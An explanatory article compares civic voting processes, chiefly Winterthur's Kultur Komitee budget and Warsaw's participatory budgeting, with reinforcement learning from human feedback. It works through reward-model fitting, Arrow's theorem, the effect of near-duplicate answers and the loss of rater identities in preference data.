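# Differences between civic voting systems and training AI on human feedback

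## How a city vote and AI training each turn opinions into a decision

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Its modern form dates from the 1950s, when Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, unless it always follows one person's ranking. The theory was rarely applied for decades, but some cities and foundations have recently begun using its rules to divide budgets and pick members of citizens' panels. Some researchers now want AI developers to use it too.

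AI developers have a problem that looks similar, because language models learn partly from people's opinions about which answers are good, and people disagree. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare model answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the AI model to score well on it. Supporters of using social choice theory in RLHF could argue that what worked in the cities should work here too, but the strength of that argument depends on how similar the two processes are.

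The civic processes most relevant to this comparison are participatory budgeting and citizens' assemblies. In participatory budgeting, which began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, residents vote on which projects receive a share of public or foundation money. In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lot to be broadly representative of the population hear experts, deliberate on a policy question and write recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016–2018, for example, shaped the country's referendum on abortion. A civic deployment is either process run with a method from social choice research.

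### The Kultur Komitee in Winterthur

The Kultur Komitee (culture committee) in Winterthur, Switzerland, is a cross between a city vote and AI training. Every year a few dozen residents divide roughly CHF 400,000 among local cultural projects. In the 2025 round, 38 residents evaluated 121 proposals and gave CHF 378,901 to 43 of them, according to *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025). Joshua Yang, a researcher at ETH Zurich, helped design the process, and Noemi Scheurer helps run it.

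A private non-profit foundation, the Stiftung für Kunst, Kultur und Geschichte (SKKG), started the committee and pays for it. According to the foundation's own interim evaluation, *Partizipativ fördern. Gemeinsam lernen* (Stauffiger, 2025), its board adopted the idea in summer 2020, set a budget and approved four rounds. The board wanted to find out what giving away decision power is like. It put two project leads in charge so that the committee would run separately from the foundation's other work, though SKKG (2021) stated in a press release that the leads take important decisions in consultation with the foundation. The city plays a small part, with its residents' registration office helping with the draw.

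For the 2025 round, the organisers drew 250 adults from the municipal register. Forty-two agreed to take part, and four soon dropped out. Members received CHF 500 each for work that ran from November 2024 to April 2025. The lottery did not produce a cross-section of the city, because five out of six people did not take up the invitation. The median age was 52, and about six in ten members had a tertiary education. Stauffiger found that the first three committees did not mirror the population either.

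The committee members began by meeting for a day and a half in November 2024 to write eight "impact fields", the goals that the money should serve. Each member then spread 15 points over the fields online, and the totals became weights, from 19% for curiosity and learning and 18% for community and connection down to 6% for tradition and history. In the same exercise, they voted on how much of the budget should follow these shared goals and how much should follow individual votes. Answers for the shared part ranged from 20% to 80%, with a median of 50%, so the committee split the budget in half. The organisers printed the eight fields in the public call for projects, and applicants could ask for between CHF 3,000 and CHF 40,000.

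Before the decision day, each member read and rated a random sample of 30 proposals at home. The organisers used these ratings to sort the projects into themes and did not count them towards the result. Thirty-six members met on 1 March 2025. In the morning, they split into one group for each impact field, discussed projects and gave them group points. In the afternoon, each member walked around a display of all 121 proposals and spread 20 personal points over at least three of them.

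A computer then combined the two sets of points using a variant of the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend only on projects that voter supports. In Winterthur, half of the CHF 380,000 was split equally among the members, about CHF 5,300 for each person present. The other half was divided among the impact fields in proportion to their weights, which gave the curiosity and learning field about CHF 36,000. A project won funding only if its supporters could cover its cost from these virtual budgets. One winner, a puppet theatre that tours the neighbourhoods by bicycle, asked for CHF 14,893. It had 37 points from 17 individuals and 26 from the groups, and Yang and Scheurer report that neither would have been enough alone.

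The organisers showed the results on a screen the same afternoon, along with "voting receipts" that list how much of each project's cost came from each member and each field. Each member also adopted one or two of the projects to check on over the following year.

Yang and Scheurer compared the outcome with the simple rule most participatory budgets use, which funds projects in order of votes until the money runs out. Under that rule, individual votes alone would have funded 35 projects at an average cost of CHF 10,855, and group points alone would have funded 33 at CHF 11,476. The actual process funded 43 at CHF 8,812. This is decent evidence that the process spread the money more widely, but the comparison changes both the rule and the input, because Yang and Scheurer did not apply the simple rule to the combined points. They also scored how well each set of projects fulfilled the eight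 fields, and the actual set scored 86.0, against 71.0 and 68.5 for the other two. That gap comes mostly from the number of projects, since all three sets score about two per project.

Of the 32 members who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or rather satisfied with their say in the selection, although several admitted that they had not understood the algorithm. Members also influenced each other a good deal. An increase of one standard deviation in a member's own rating of a project at home multiplied the odds that the member would give it personal points by 1.69, while the same increase in support from other people's groups multiplied them by 2.94. The organisers had shown everyone the group totals before the personal vote, so the morning's group work partly shaped the afternoon's votes.

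### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned to produce text. Developers collect prompts, which are questions or instructions a user might type, and have the model write two or more answers to each. A rater, usually someone the developer hires through an online work platform, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, which produces one comparison. Some developers instead ask raters to rank several answers, then split the ranking into pairs.

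No company can collect comparisons on everything a user may ask. So the next step is to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives any prompt and answer a numerical score meant to predict human judgment. The link between scores and comparisons is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians published long before there were language models. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set it out, the probability that answer *a* beats answer *b* is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

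P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(*a*) − r(*b*))))

Suppose the reward model gives *a* a score of 2 and *b* a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater will prefer *a* is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. A difference of 3 raises the probability to 95%, and a difference of zero gives 50%.

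To fit the reward model, the developers start from the comparisons and look for the scores that make them most probable. If 73 out of 100 raters preferred *a*, and nothing else constrained the scores, the best gap between the two scores would be the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1. In practice, the reward model is a large neural network that has to fit all the comparisons at once, and it applies what it learns from one prompt to others.

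Social choice theory is relevant here because the 73% can mean two different things. Either everybody would agree after careful thought that *a* is better and 27 people made a mistake, or 73 people firmly want one kind of answer and 27 firmly want another. The formula gives the same score in both cases. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. If the conflicts are real, fitting the reward model settles them without anyone having picked a rule for doing so.

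In the last step, the developers train the policy, which is the AI model treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers to each prompt. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some methods are shorter, such as Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons.

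### How much current training still depends on human comparisons

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues called RLHF the primary method OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google used to make their language models more capable and controllable. It is now harder to say how much training relies on human raters, because developers have two other sources of reward.

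One source is AI feedback guided by written principles. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has used a version of this, called constitutional AI, since 2023. In the original design, people write a list of principles. A model then reads a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and its probability of picking one answer over the other is used to train the reward model in place of a rater's choice. The other source is the automatic check, in which a program tests whether code runs correctly or a sum has the right result, without using anyone's preference.

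Anthropic uses AI feedback for part of the work that human raters do in RLHF, according to its own documents. *Claude's new constitution*, a post from January 2026, explains that Claude uses the company's written principles to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, which the company can use to train later models. The *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" but doesn't specify whether the preferences came from people or from a model. People are still involved in the process, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the technical report published with that model in 2026, has a section on crowd workers.

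So at least this one company still uses preferences between answers in training. These statements do not show what share of the preferences comes from human raters or how much of the reward comes from automatic checks. Other laboratories may well do things differently.

This limits how much of AI training a comparison with voting can cover. When a program checks the answer, there is little to vote on. If a model applies written principles instead, disagreement between people remains, because somebody had to choose the principles. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the same aggregation problem one level up, and add that someone must still use discretion when two principles conflict. In a fairly close parallel, Winterthur's committee wrote its eight impact fields and voted on their weights before it looked at any projects.

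### The case for social choice in AI training

Conitzer and colleagues observe that RLHF is already a way of making collective decisions. Someone has to choose the raters, the criteria they apply, the form of their feedback and the way to combine it. Social choice theorists have worked on such questions for decades, and Conitzer and colleagues criticise AI developers for answering them ad hoc.

They expect three benefits from a more principled approach. The system would probably be fairer, because it would take in the views of a broader group. It would probably be more accurate on questions of fact, since research on "epistemic democracy" suggests that votes can be a good way to settle them, and a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. More people would also accept the result.

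The paper also sketches three ways this could work. In the first, several raters rank the same set of answers, the developers merge the rankings using a voting rule they have openly chosen, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In the second, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. They then simulate a sample of people who represent everyone the AI system affects, and combine the predicted ratings with an explicit formula. The third treats ethical principles as the voters, each with its own ranking of the answers. The Winterthur committee did something very similar a year later, when it gave each impact field its own budget.

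Conitzer and colleagues argue mainly from theory, using theorems, known failures of particular voting rules and plausible expectations about fairness. They mention citizens' assemblies as a source of methods for choosing a representative group of raters. They say that whether democratic norms for voting also apply to AI needs discussion, and they do not claim that social choice will work in AI training because it has worked in cities. An argument from civic success would add to their case and need its own support.

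### What the civic record can add

Theory can prove what a rule does if people behave as the model assumes, but someone has to try the rule to find out whether they do, and whether an organiser can run it on a Saturday with forty people in a hall. Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Computational Social Choice*, where they say they think researchers in their field too often stop at theorems. They want more projects that start with a concrete problem and continue until the solution is in use, partly because such projects reveal constraints that the models left out.

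One example is Polkadot, a blockchain network that uses a voting rule to select the operators who validate its transactions. The rule had to prevent any group from getting more than its fair share of seats, run at large scale, and let others verify the result. Researchers had previously paid little attention to these requirements, and work on them led to new algorithms.

In 2024 the Winterthur committee gave out half its money by an online vote under the Method of Equal Shares and the other half by group discussion. Several members were unsure whether to back the projects they would enjoy themselves or to judge on behalf of the city, a confusion the organisers could not have discovered from a theorem. The vote had also settled the most popular proposals before any group discussed them. The organisers responded in 2025 with a design that used separate group points and personal points for the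 same list of projects. People who rate AI answers could easily be just as unsure whether to mark the answer they like or the one they think people in general ought to get.

Baumeister and colleagues estimate, however, that applied work of this kind is a very small fraction of research in the field. They present participatory budgeting under the Method of Equal Shares and the selection of citizens' assemblies as success stories, chosen to encourage others, so these examples don't show how often such projects fail. The Method of Equal Shares was first used in Wieliczka, a small Polish city near Kraków, because its developers had personal contacts there, and the city tried it only in an experimental budget for ecological projects. Other cities became more open to it after that went well. Starting small with people who trust the developers is sensible, but it means the early results come from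 unusually favorable conditions.

The same paper mentions RLHF as an example of an ad hoc procedure with a known flaw. The standard method is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it is preferred to the others, averaged over voters, and it shares that rule's weakness to near-duplicate options. This result is also theoretical, and no city was involved in finding it.

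### Where the two settings differ

The most compact comparison of the two problems is the four-row table in Dai and Fleisig's *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024).

| | Social choice | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives (the options to choose among) | Fixed and finite, such as the candidates in an election | Raters see only samples from a structured but infinite space of prompts and answers |
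| Inputs | A fixed set of voters, often with a full ranking of the options from each | Raters, who may not represent the population, compare some of the options; nothing guarantees who judges what |
| Goal | One winner, or a set number of winners | A reward function that scores any alternative, including unseen ones |
| Evaluation | Axioms, which are properties a good rule should have, or distortion | Generalization: how well the reward model, or a policy that uses it, does on all possible prompts and answers |

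In the last row, distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total benefit and the total benefit of what a rule selects from limited information. Generalization means applying what was learned from collected judgments to prompts, answers or people not in the data. Dai and Fleisig count a prompt and its answer together as one alternative, because the reward model must be able to score any such pair. The equivalent in an election would be using the ballots to grade every candidate on the list and any candidate who might enter later.

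The left-hand column describes textbook social choice, which real civic processes do not always match. Winterthur fits the first row well, since the list of 121 projects was closed before anyone voted, but it fits the second row badly. Nobody ranked all the projects, the members had read only about a quarter of them in advance, and Yang and Scheurer concede that much of the decision day was spent reading unfamiliar proposals. The volunteers were also not representative of the city. In these respects, the committee was more like a group of raters than the table suggests.

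A list of differences also does not show which of them matter. RLHF raters work at screens and the Winterthur members met in a hall, but we can't tell from that alone whether equal budgets are a good idea. A difference weakens a civic lesson only if the lesson's success depended on the feature that differs. Applying this test means stating the lesson, working out why it succeeded, and checking whether AI training lacks what made it succeed. Sometimes a proof includes the feature among its assumptions, or organisers have run the process both with and without it. Often there is no such evidence, and whether the lesson depended on the feature is a matter of judgment.

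The lesson from the confusion of 2024 was to tell people whether they are expressing their own taste or judging for everybody. This doesn't seem to depend on a closed list of projects or a budget, so it can still apply to the infinite space of answers in the right-hand column. Voting receipts are harder to carry over to AI training. A receipt can show who paid for the puppet theatre because the theatre had a price and the committee funded it once, as one item on a list. An answer from a language model has no price, and the comparisons behind it were mostly about other answers to other prompts.

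## Short lists of options and open-ended answers

Whoever controls the agenda by deciding what people vote on can strongly influence the result before anyone votes. In participatory budgeting, several groups share this control. In RLHF, the model writes the options, and the developer controls most of the conditions under which it does so.

### How projects get onto a ballot

*The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (Rey and Maly, 2023) lists the steps that most participatory budgets follow. Residents propose projects, typically at meetings the municipality holds. Officials keep the proposals that are feasible and meet the rules, and the officials or the proposers estimate the costs. Residents then vote on this shortlist. Warsaw's municipal vote in 2023 had 138 projects, a long list but one that a patient resident could read in full.

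In Winterthur, the committee's impact fields and the organisers' limits on requests could each keep some ideas off the list. But the members could see the whole list before they voted, and an applicant whose project was not on it could ask why.

Social choice researchers have written little about how to put together the list of options. Rey and Maly knew of only one paper in computational social choice that looked at any stage other than the vote, so an AI developer who wants advice on making a good list would do better to ask people who organise civic votes.

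### How answers reach a rater

Nobody could make such a list in RLHF. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments can produce about 10^470 different texts that are 100 fragments long. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to write down. Raters see a tiny sample, which the model generates in response to whatever prompts the developer has collected.

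Sometimes the raters have a say in the prompts. According to *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025), crowd workers at Anthropic could talk to the model about any topic. But they had no say in which answers it offered them. A city that worked this way would ask residents for topics and then write all the projects itself.

It isn't obvious what counts as an option in RLHF. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt, but the reward model scores prompt–answer pairs across all prompts. It therefore puts an answer about tax and an answer about soup on the same scale, though no rater compares them. Conitzer and colleagues also consider treating every possible setting of the network's parameters as an option. This would be closest to an election, because people would be choosing the model itself, but nobody could understand the options.

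The model's earlier training therefore has a lot of influence on the agenda. An answer that the model almost never writes will almost never reach a rater, however much people would have liked it. The starting model also keeps a hold on the result at the end. In an idealised version of the last training step, which Halpern and colleagues set out, the trained policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

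starting probability × exp(β × reward)

where β is a number that the developer picks, and a higher β lets the policy move further from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives one answer a probability of 10% and another 0.1%. With β at 1, the rare answer needs a reward 4.6 points higher to catch up, and a gap that large means that 99% of raters would prefer it. With β at 10, a gap of 0.46 is enough, which corresponds to 61% of raters. An answer with a starting probability of zero never catches up.

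Developers could share some of this control. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating all possible answers as options and letting people write the answer they would prefer, which is fairly close to an open call for projects. Writing an answer is much more work for raters than picking one of two, though, and Procaccia and colleagues point out that RLHF is attractive partly because picking is easy.

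### Arrow's theorem without a closed list

Arrow's impossibility theorem is the best-known result in social choice theory, so it is a natural one to try on RLHF. With three or more options, a rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions only if it always follows one person's ranking:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking covers every pair of options and is consistent, so that if the group prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
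- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B, whatever they think of C. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to RLHF, with raters as the voters and model outputs as the options. In his example, 30% of raters rank three outputs in the order 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 wins if only first places count. But if output 3 is eliminated for having the fewest first places, and its supporters' votes move to their next choice, output 1 wins with 55%. (Mishra's text appears to have these two winners the wrong way round.) No output beats both of the others in pairwise comparisons, because the majorities form a cycle in which 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer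 3 to 1.

Mishra concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training AI models through RLHF while treating all raters equally. Two companies whose raters had the same preferences could end up with different models simply because they combined those preferences differently. He therefore wants developers to publish their voting rule in the model card, a public document describing the model.

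Arrow's theorem applies to any list of three or more options, though textbooks usually explain it with a short list of candidates. Adding options doesn't avoid the theorem, because under independence the group's ranking of any three answers depends only on what raters think of those three, so the proof applies to each trio by itself.

How the possible answers relate to one another could matter more than how many there are. Suppose raters cared only about length, and each liked an answer less the further it was from their ideal length. Majority preferences would then never form a cycle, and Arrow's theorem would not apply, because the voting rule would no longer have to handle every combination of rankings. Near-identical answers also restrict the possible rankings, since most people will rank them close together. But real answers differ in accuracy, tone, politics and much else. If raters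 could plausibly rank some three answers in any order, Arrow's theorem applies to those three.

The theorem assumes that people rank all the options, but they don't rank answers to unrelated prompts, such as one about taxes and one about soup, against each other. It therefore fits several answers to the same prompt much better than it fits prompt–answer pairs in general.

Dai and Fleisig are more cautious than Mishra about applying results from one field to the other. Any condition on a reward model's scores has to specify whether it covers only the answers and raters in the data or also answers and people outside it. Some of the usual conditions on voting rules, such as the requirement that a rule never produce a tie, have no clear translation, but Dai and Fleisig restate others. In their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population prefers one answer to another by more than a certain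 margin, the reward model must score the preferred answer higher by more than that margin, even if no rater ever saw either answer.

Although these are good reasons not to copy the conditions word for word, Arrow's theorem still applies to RLHF, because scores always imply a ranking. A reward model that gives three answers scores of 3, 2 and 1 has ranked them completely and consistently. In the ideal case it ranks them by Borda count, so it violates the independence condition.

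Giving up a condition is also less alarming than Mishra suggests. Cities hold votes even though any rule they use to rank options must break one of the conditions too. Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson that a rule should relax independence, which leaves many rules to choose from. The choice matters. In an example they give, three well-known rules produce three different rankings from the same 23 ballots. Arrow's theorem is therefore a reason for developers to choose a rule deliberately and publish it, as Mishra recommends, rather than to give up on voting rules.

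Mishra also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. If a rule has to handle every combination of preferences and respect unanimous ones, it can't also guarantee two people the final say on even one private matter each. Mishra infers that no single model can respect everyone's private preferences, and he recommends building models for narrower groups. The length of the list makes no difference here either, because conflicts between what people want for themselves and what they want for others can arise with a handful of options.

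### How a paraphrase can change the order

Without independence, adding an option can change the order of the existing ones. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant, which 52% prefer, and an Indian one. Someone then argues that the Chinese restaurant's two floors should be separate options. Half of its supporters rank one floor first, and half rank the other first. If the option with the most first places wins, the group now goes to the Indian restaurant, which has 48% against 26% for each floor.

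The two floors are clones, meaning nearly identical options. In this vote they hurt each other by splitting their support. Under the Borda count, a clone can instead help the option it copies.

Suppose a prompt has two answers, *a* and *b*, and 60% of raters prefer *a*. The model then produces *b′*, a slightly worse paraphrase of *b*. Now 60% of raters rank the answers *a*, *b*, *b′* and 40% rank them *b*, *b′*, *a*. The shares of raters who prefer each answer to each of the others are as follows:

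| | Against *a* | Against *b* | Against *b′* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| *b* | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| *b′* | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

*a* leads *b* by 60 to 40 until *b′* is added. Then *b* leads by 0.7 to 0.6, although nobody has changed their mind about *a* and *b*. This happens because *b* beats its paraphrase, *b′*, every time, and the average gives that win as much weight as a win against *a*.

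The same thing happens to the reward model. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put *b* about 0.3 above *a*. These scores predict that 58% of raters would choose *b* over *a*, although 60% choose *a*. Training then pushes the policy towards *b*.

The example works only if enough raters prefer *b* to its paraphrase *b′*. If they were evenly split, *b* would average only 0.45 and *a* would stay ahead. The order changes once more than 80% prefer *b* to *b′*. A typo or a clumsy sentence in *b′* could easily produce that majority, since people who disagree about the substance of an answer can still agree about its spelling. Their agreement about the spelling then counts in favour of *b*'s substance.

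Clones are probably common in RLHF, because models tend to give a few main answers to a prompt in many wordings. Developers can find and merge exact copies, but reordered or wordier versions are harder to catch. Halpern and colleagues observe that the number of versions in the data reflects the sampling and filtering as much as what people prefer. Anyone who can add answers to the data also has a form of agenda control, because they could help a favourite by adding bad paraphrases of it.

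### Weighting answers by the space they cover

Procaccia and colleagues adapt resistance to clones to reward models. They represent each answer as a point in space, with similar answers close together. A method passes their test if adding an answer close enough to an existing one barely changes any existing score, and the two answers get almost the same score. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model, with a penalty on large scores, fails this test.

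Their repair weights each answer by the share of the whole answer space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In their illustration, the answer space is a square with answers at three of its corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They then add a fourth answer very near one of the corners weighted 0.375. The new answer gets 0.395 and the answer beside it drops to 0.025, so the two together have 0.42, slightly more than the 0.375 that the original answer had alone. The other two weights fall only a little, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24.

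The repair works well when raters see no difference between the copies. Suppose 60% prefer *a* to *b*, raters are evenly split between *a* and a third answer *c*, and 65% prefer *b* to *c*. Then *a*'s average share against the other answers is 0.55, and *b*'s is 0.525. Adding an exact duplicate of *c* puts *b* ahead, by 0.567 to 0.533, because *b* does better than *a* against *c* and the comparison with *c* now counts twice. Giving each copy of *c* half the weight restores *a*'s lead.

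It doesn't fix the example with the paraphrase, however. If *a* has a weight of ½ while *b* and *b′* have ¼ each, and each answer counts as tying with itself, the weighted averages are 0.575 for *b* and 0.55 for *a*. The weights help somewhat, since more than 90% of raters, rather than 80%, would now have to prefer *b* to *b′* to put *b* ahead of *a*. But the proof assumes that a rater's opinion changes only gradually as an answer changes, so that two nearly identical answers split the raters almost evenly. A typo that everyone notices violates that assumption.

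Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. With the original data, the standard method gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates, it gave descriptions about art the highest. The weighted method gave about the same rewards in both cases.

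This shows that the problem can occur in a working reward model and that the weights can fix it. It doesn't show how often the problem occurs, as the researchers stress. They suspect that ordinary answers to this prompt would fall less neatly into categories. No humans rated the answers. Their theory also assumes many comparisons between every pair of answers, while in practice raters may see each generated answer only once. They suggest grouping similar answers first, which might solve this but requires another decision, about what counts as similar.

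That decision is the main weakness of the approach. The weights depend on how the developer turns text into points, how they measure distance, and what they take the whole space to be. For Paris, the researchers used a high-dimensional cube and got similar results with other choices. Halpern and colleagues write that developers no longer have to detect duplicates, but they have to specify when two answers are close. Two medical answers that differ by one "not" may be close on many measures, even though one could kill the patient. The method also gives a lot of weight to comparisons with unusual answers, even nonsensical ones, because an answer unlike anything else in the data covers a large region.

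A reward model can give two answers different scores only if it represents them differently, so the choice of representation determines which answers count as separate options. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give an example in which two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. With a crude representation that doesn't distinguish A from C, the model has to give both the same score, so it predicts an even split between them when the real split is two to one. A finer representation separates all three answers, but then no scores can fit the cycle, because A would have to be about 0.69 above B, B about 0.69 above C, and C about 0.69 above A.

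Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and three sets of real preferences. More detailed representations lost less information but made the raters' preferences harder to fit with a single score, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. So a developer still has to choose how detailed to make the representation.

A different voting rule would not entirely remove the problem either. Maximal lotteries, for example, choose a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. Exact copies of an answer don't affect them, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, no matter how close they are to the original.

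### Split and duplicate projects in city budgets

City ballots can have near-duplicates too. If residents have a limited number of points, as in Winterthur, two similar theatre projects may split their supporters the way the two floors split the diners. If residents can approve as many projects as they like, and the city funds projects in order of votes, a copy takes no votes from the original. A popular project and its copy could then both win and use money that would have gone to something else.

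Applicants might also gain by splitting a project. Suppose a city has CHF 100,000 to spend. A library costing CHF 60,000 gets 500 votes, and a park costing the same gets 400. The library wins, leaving CHF 40,000, which is too little for the park. If the park's supporters had proposed it as two halves at CHF 30,000 each, the remaining money would have paid for one of them.

Rey and Maly describe two theoretical tests for such cases. In the splitting test, several smaller projects with the same total cost and the same supporters replace a winning project, and at least one of them must win. In the merging test, a single project replaces several winning ones and must also win. A rule that picks the affordable set of projects with the most total approvals passes the splitting test but fails the merging test, because each supporter's approval counts only once for a merged project. Under that rule,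 applicants do better to split big projects. A rule that weights approvals by cost passes both tests.

Rey and Maly list both questions as open for the Method of Equal Shares. The method does limit duplicates in one way, because supporters who have paid for one copy have less money left for another.

These results don't show how often residents split projects or whether it has ever changed an outcome. Cities face a comparable problem in principle, but it is probably milder there because officials read the list before the vote. If they find the same playground on it twice, they can ask the proposers to merge the two. Each copy also has a price, and Winterthur's minimum request of CHF 3,000 limited how finely an applicant could split a project, whereas a model can paraphrase an answer with very little computation.

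The effect of a duplicate also depends on the voting method. When residents approve projects and the city funds them in order of votes, a duplicate that wins no money doesn't affect the other projects. In the RLHF example, however, including *b′* determined the order of *a* and *b* even though *b′* came last.

### What depended on a closed list

Several things that worked in Winterthur depended on a list short enough to read in full. Any member who read it carefully could have spotted a duplicate. Screening also needs a closed list to be complete. Officials can check every project that might win, but a developer can check only a sample of what a model might write. RLHF developers therefore need substitutes. They can use a similarity measure to find duplicates, and instead of a full list they can publish how they chose the prompts and how they sampled and filtered the answers. Outsiders could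 criticise those choices, but they still couldn't look up whether a particular answer had ever been an option.

Neither publishing the voting rule nor holding an open call for proposals requires a closed list of options. The choice of rule matters as soon as there are three options, because different rules can then give different results. A developer could invite the public to submit prompts and the answers they would like to see, which would add options the model rarely produces on its own. But anyone could then submit a hundred versions of the same answer, so an open call would need protection against clones from the start.

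## Counting people and counting comparisons

A fair contrast between the scale of civic processes and AI training needs the number of people and the number of comparisons for both. The number of comparisons is the number of people multiplied by how many each makes on average. The common contrast between hundreds of civic participants and millions of AI training comparisons counts people on one side and data points on the other.

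Some city votes have thousands of participants. *Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, 2023) describes Pabulib, a public library of data from more than 650 participatory budgeting votes, most of them in Poland. At least 12,463 people took part in Warsaw in 2021, since that many voted for a single proposal to put new plants along one street.

Each ballot also contains many comparisons, so a process can easily reach millions of them. Warsaw's voters can approve up to 15 local and 10 citywide projects. Someone who approves 10 of the 138 projects on the 2023 municipal list puts each of them ahead of the other 128, which makes 1,280 comparisons. If 12,463 people did this, their ballots would contain almost 16 million. Many of these comparisons would mean little, because a voter may leave out a project without having read about it.

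The last two rows of this table are hypothetical.

| | People | Judgments per person | Options per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw's city budget | At least 12,463 in 2021 | Up to 25 approvals | 138 projects on the 2023 municipal list |
| Winterthur's committee, 2025 | 38 | 30 ratings at home, then 20 points to spread | 121 projects |
| A million comparisons from 100 raters | 100 | 10,000 | Up to 20,000 answers |
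| A million comparisons, one per rater | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2 answers |

An outsider often can't tell which of the last two rows an AI dataset resembles. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, write that such datasets typically don't record which rater made which comparison. A developer with a large dataset has therefore collected many comparisons, but hasn't necessarily asked more people than Warsaw did.

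The standard way of fitting a reward model gives every comparison the same weight, so raters who make more comparisons have more influence. If 10 raters make 900 comparisons each and another 90 make 10 each, the first 10 supply 91% of the data. Faliszewski and colleagues avoid this problem when they measure how popular different kinds of project are in Warsaw. They divide each voter's influence equally among the projects that voter approved, so a person who approves 15 projects counts no more than a person who approves one. A developer could likewise give each rater's comparisons a combined weight of one, but would need a record of who made each comparison.

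### What separate comparisons hide

Pabulib's files keep each voter's choices together, and this can change which projects look best. In an example file with ten voters, project 5 has five supporters, and projects 1 and 2 have four each. Although 1 and 2 have equal totals, funding 5 and 1 would give nine voters something they voted for, while funding 5 and 2 would do so for only seven. The Method of Equal Shares also needs complete ballots, because it tracks how much each voter has left to spend.

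RLHF data without rater identifiers are more like the totals. Halpern and colleagues describe two populations that such data can't distinguish. In one, nobody cares which of two answers the model gives. In the other, half the people strongly prefer one answer and half the other. Both populations produce a win rate of 50%, so the reward model gives the two answers the same score.

Asking each person for a second comparison can help distinguish the populations. If people are indifferent and choose at random, about half of them will give the same answer twice. If everyone has a strong preference, equal to a reward gap of 3 in one direction or the other, each person picks their favourite 95% of the time and gives the same answer twice about 91% of the time. An indifferent rater could remember their first answer and repeat it, so it would be safer to ask about a different pair of answers that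 raises the same disagreement.

If people are indifferent, either answer will do, but if they are split, the developer may want to look for a third answer that both halves can accept, or let users choose. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer that is worth 2 to everybody and another that is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The average is 2 in both cases. A developer who uses Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them, would prefer the first answer, since for two people 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. But with only one comparison from each person, the developer can't know which answer is divisive.

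### How much two comparisons can reveal

Ge and colleagues ask how few comparisons a developer needs from each person. They describe each answer by its scores on a list of features, such as formality and detail, and each person by the weights they place on those features. A person with weights of 0.6 on formality and 0.8 on detail gets a benefit of 2.2 from an answer that scores 1 on formality and 2 on detail. The squares of each person's weights must add up to one, so no one can care more strongly overall than anyone else.

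In this model, one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average benefit. The developer asks each person to compare two answers that differ in a random direction, such as one that is more formal but less detailed than the other. It then subtracts the features of the rejected answer from those of the preferred one and averages the differences across everyone. The random parts cancel, and the result is proportional to the average person's weights. Those weights give the average benefit of any answer, including answers that nobody has seen.

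But the average doesn't show how much people's preferences differ. Suppose half the population wants formal answers and the other half wants informal ones equally strongly. Every comparison then comes out at 50%, as it would if they disagreed about how much detail to include. An answer that is neutral on the disputed feature would avoid the conflict, but the developer can't tell from these results which feature that is.

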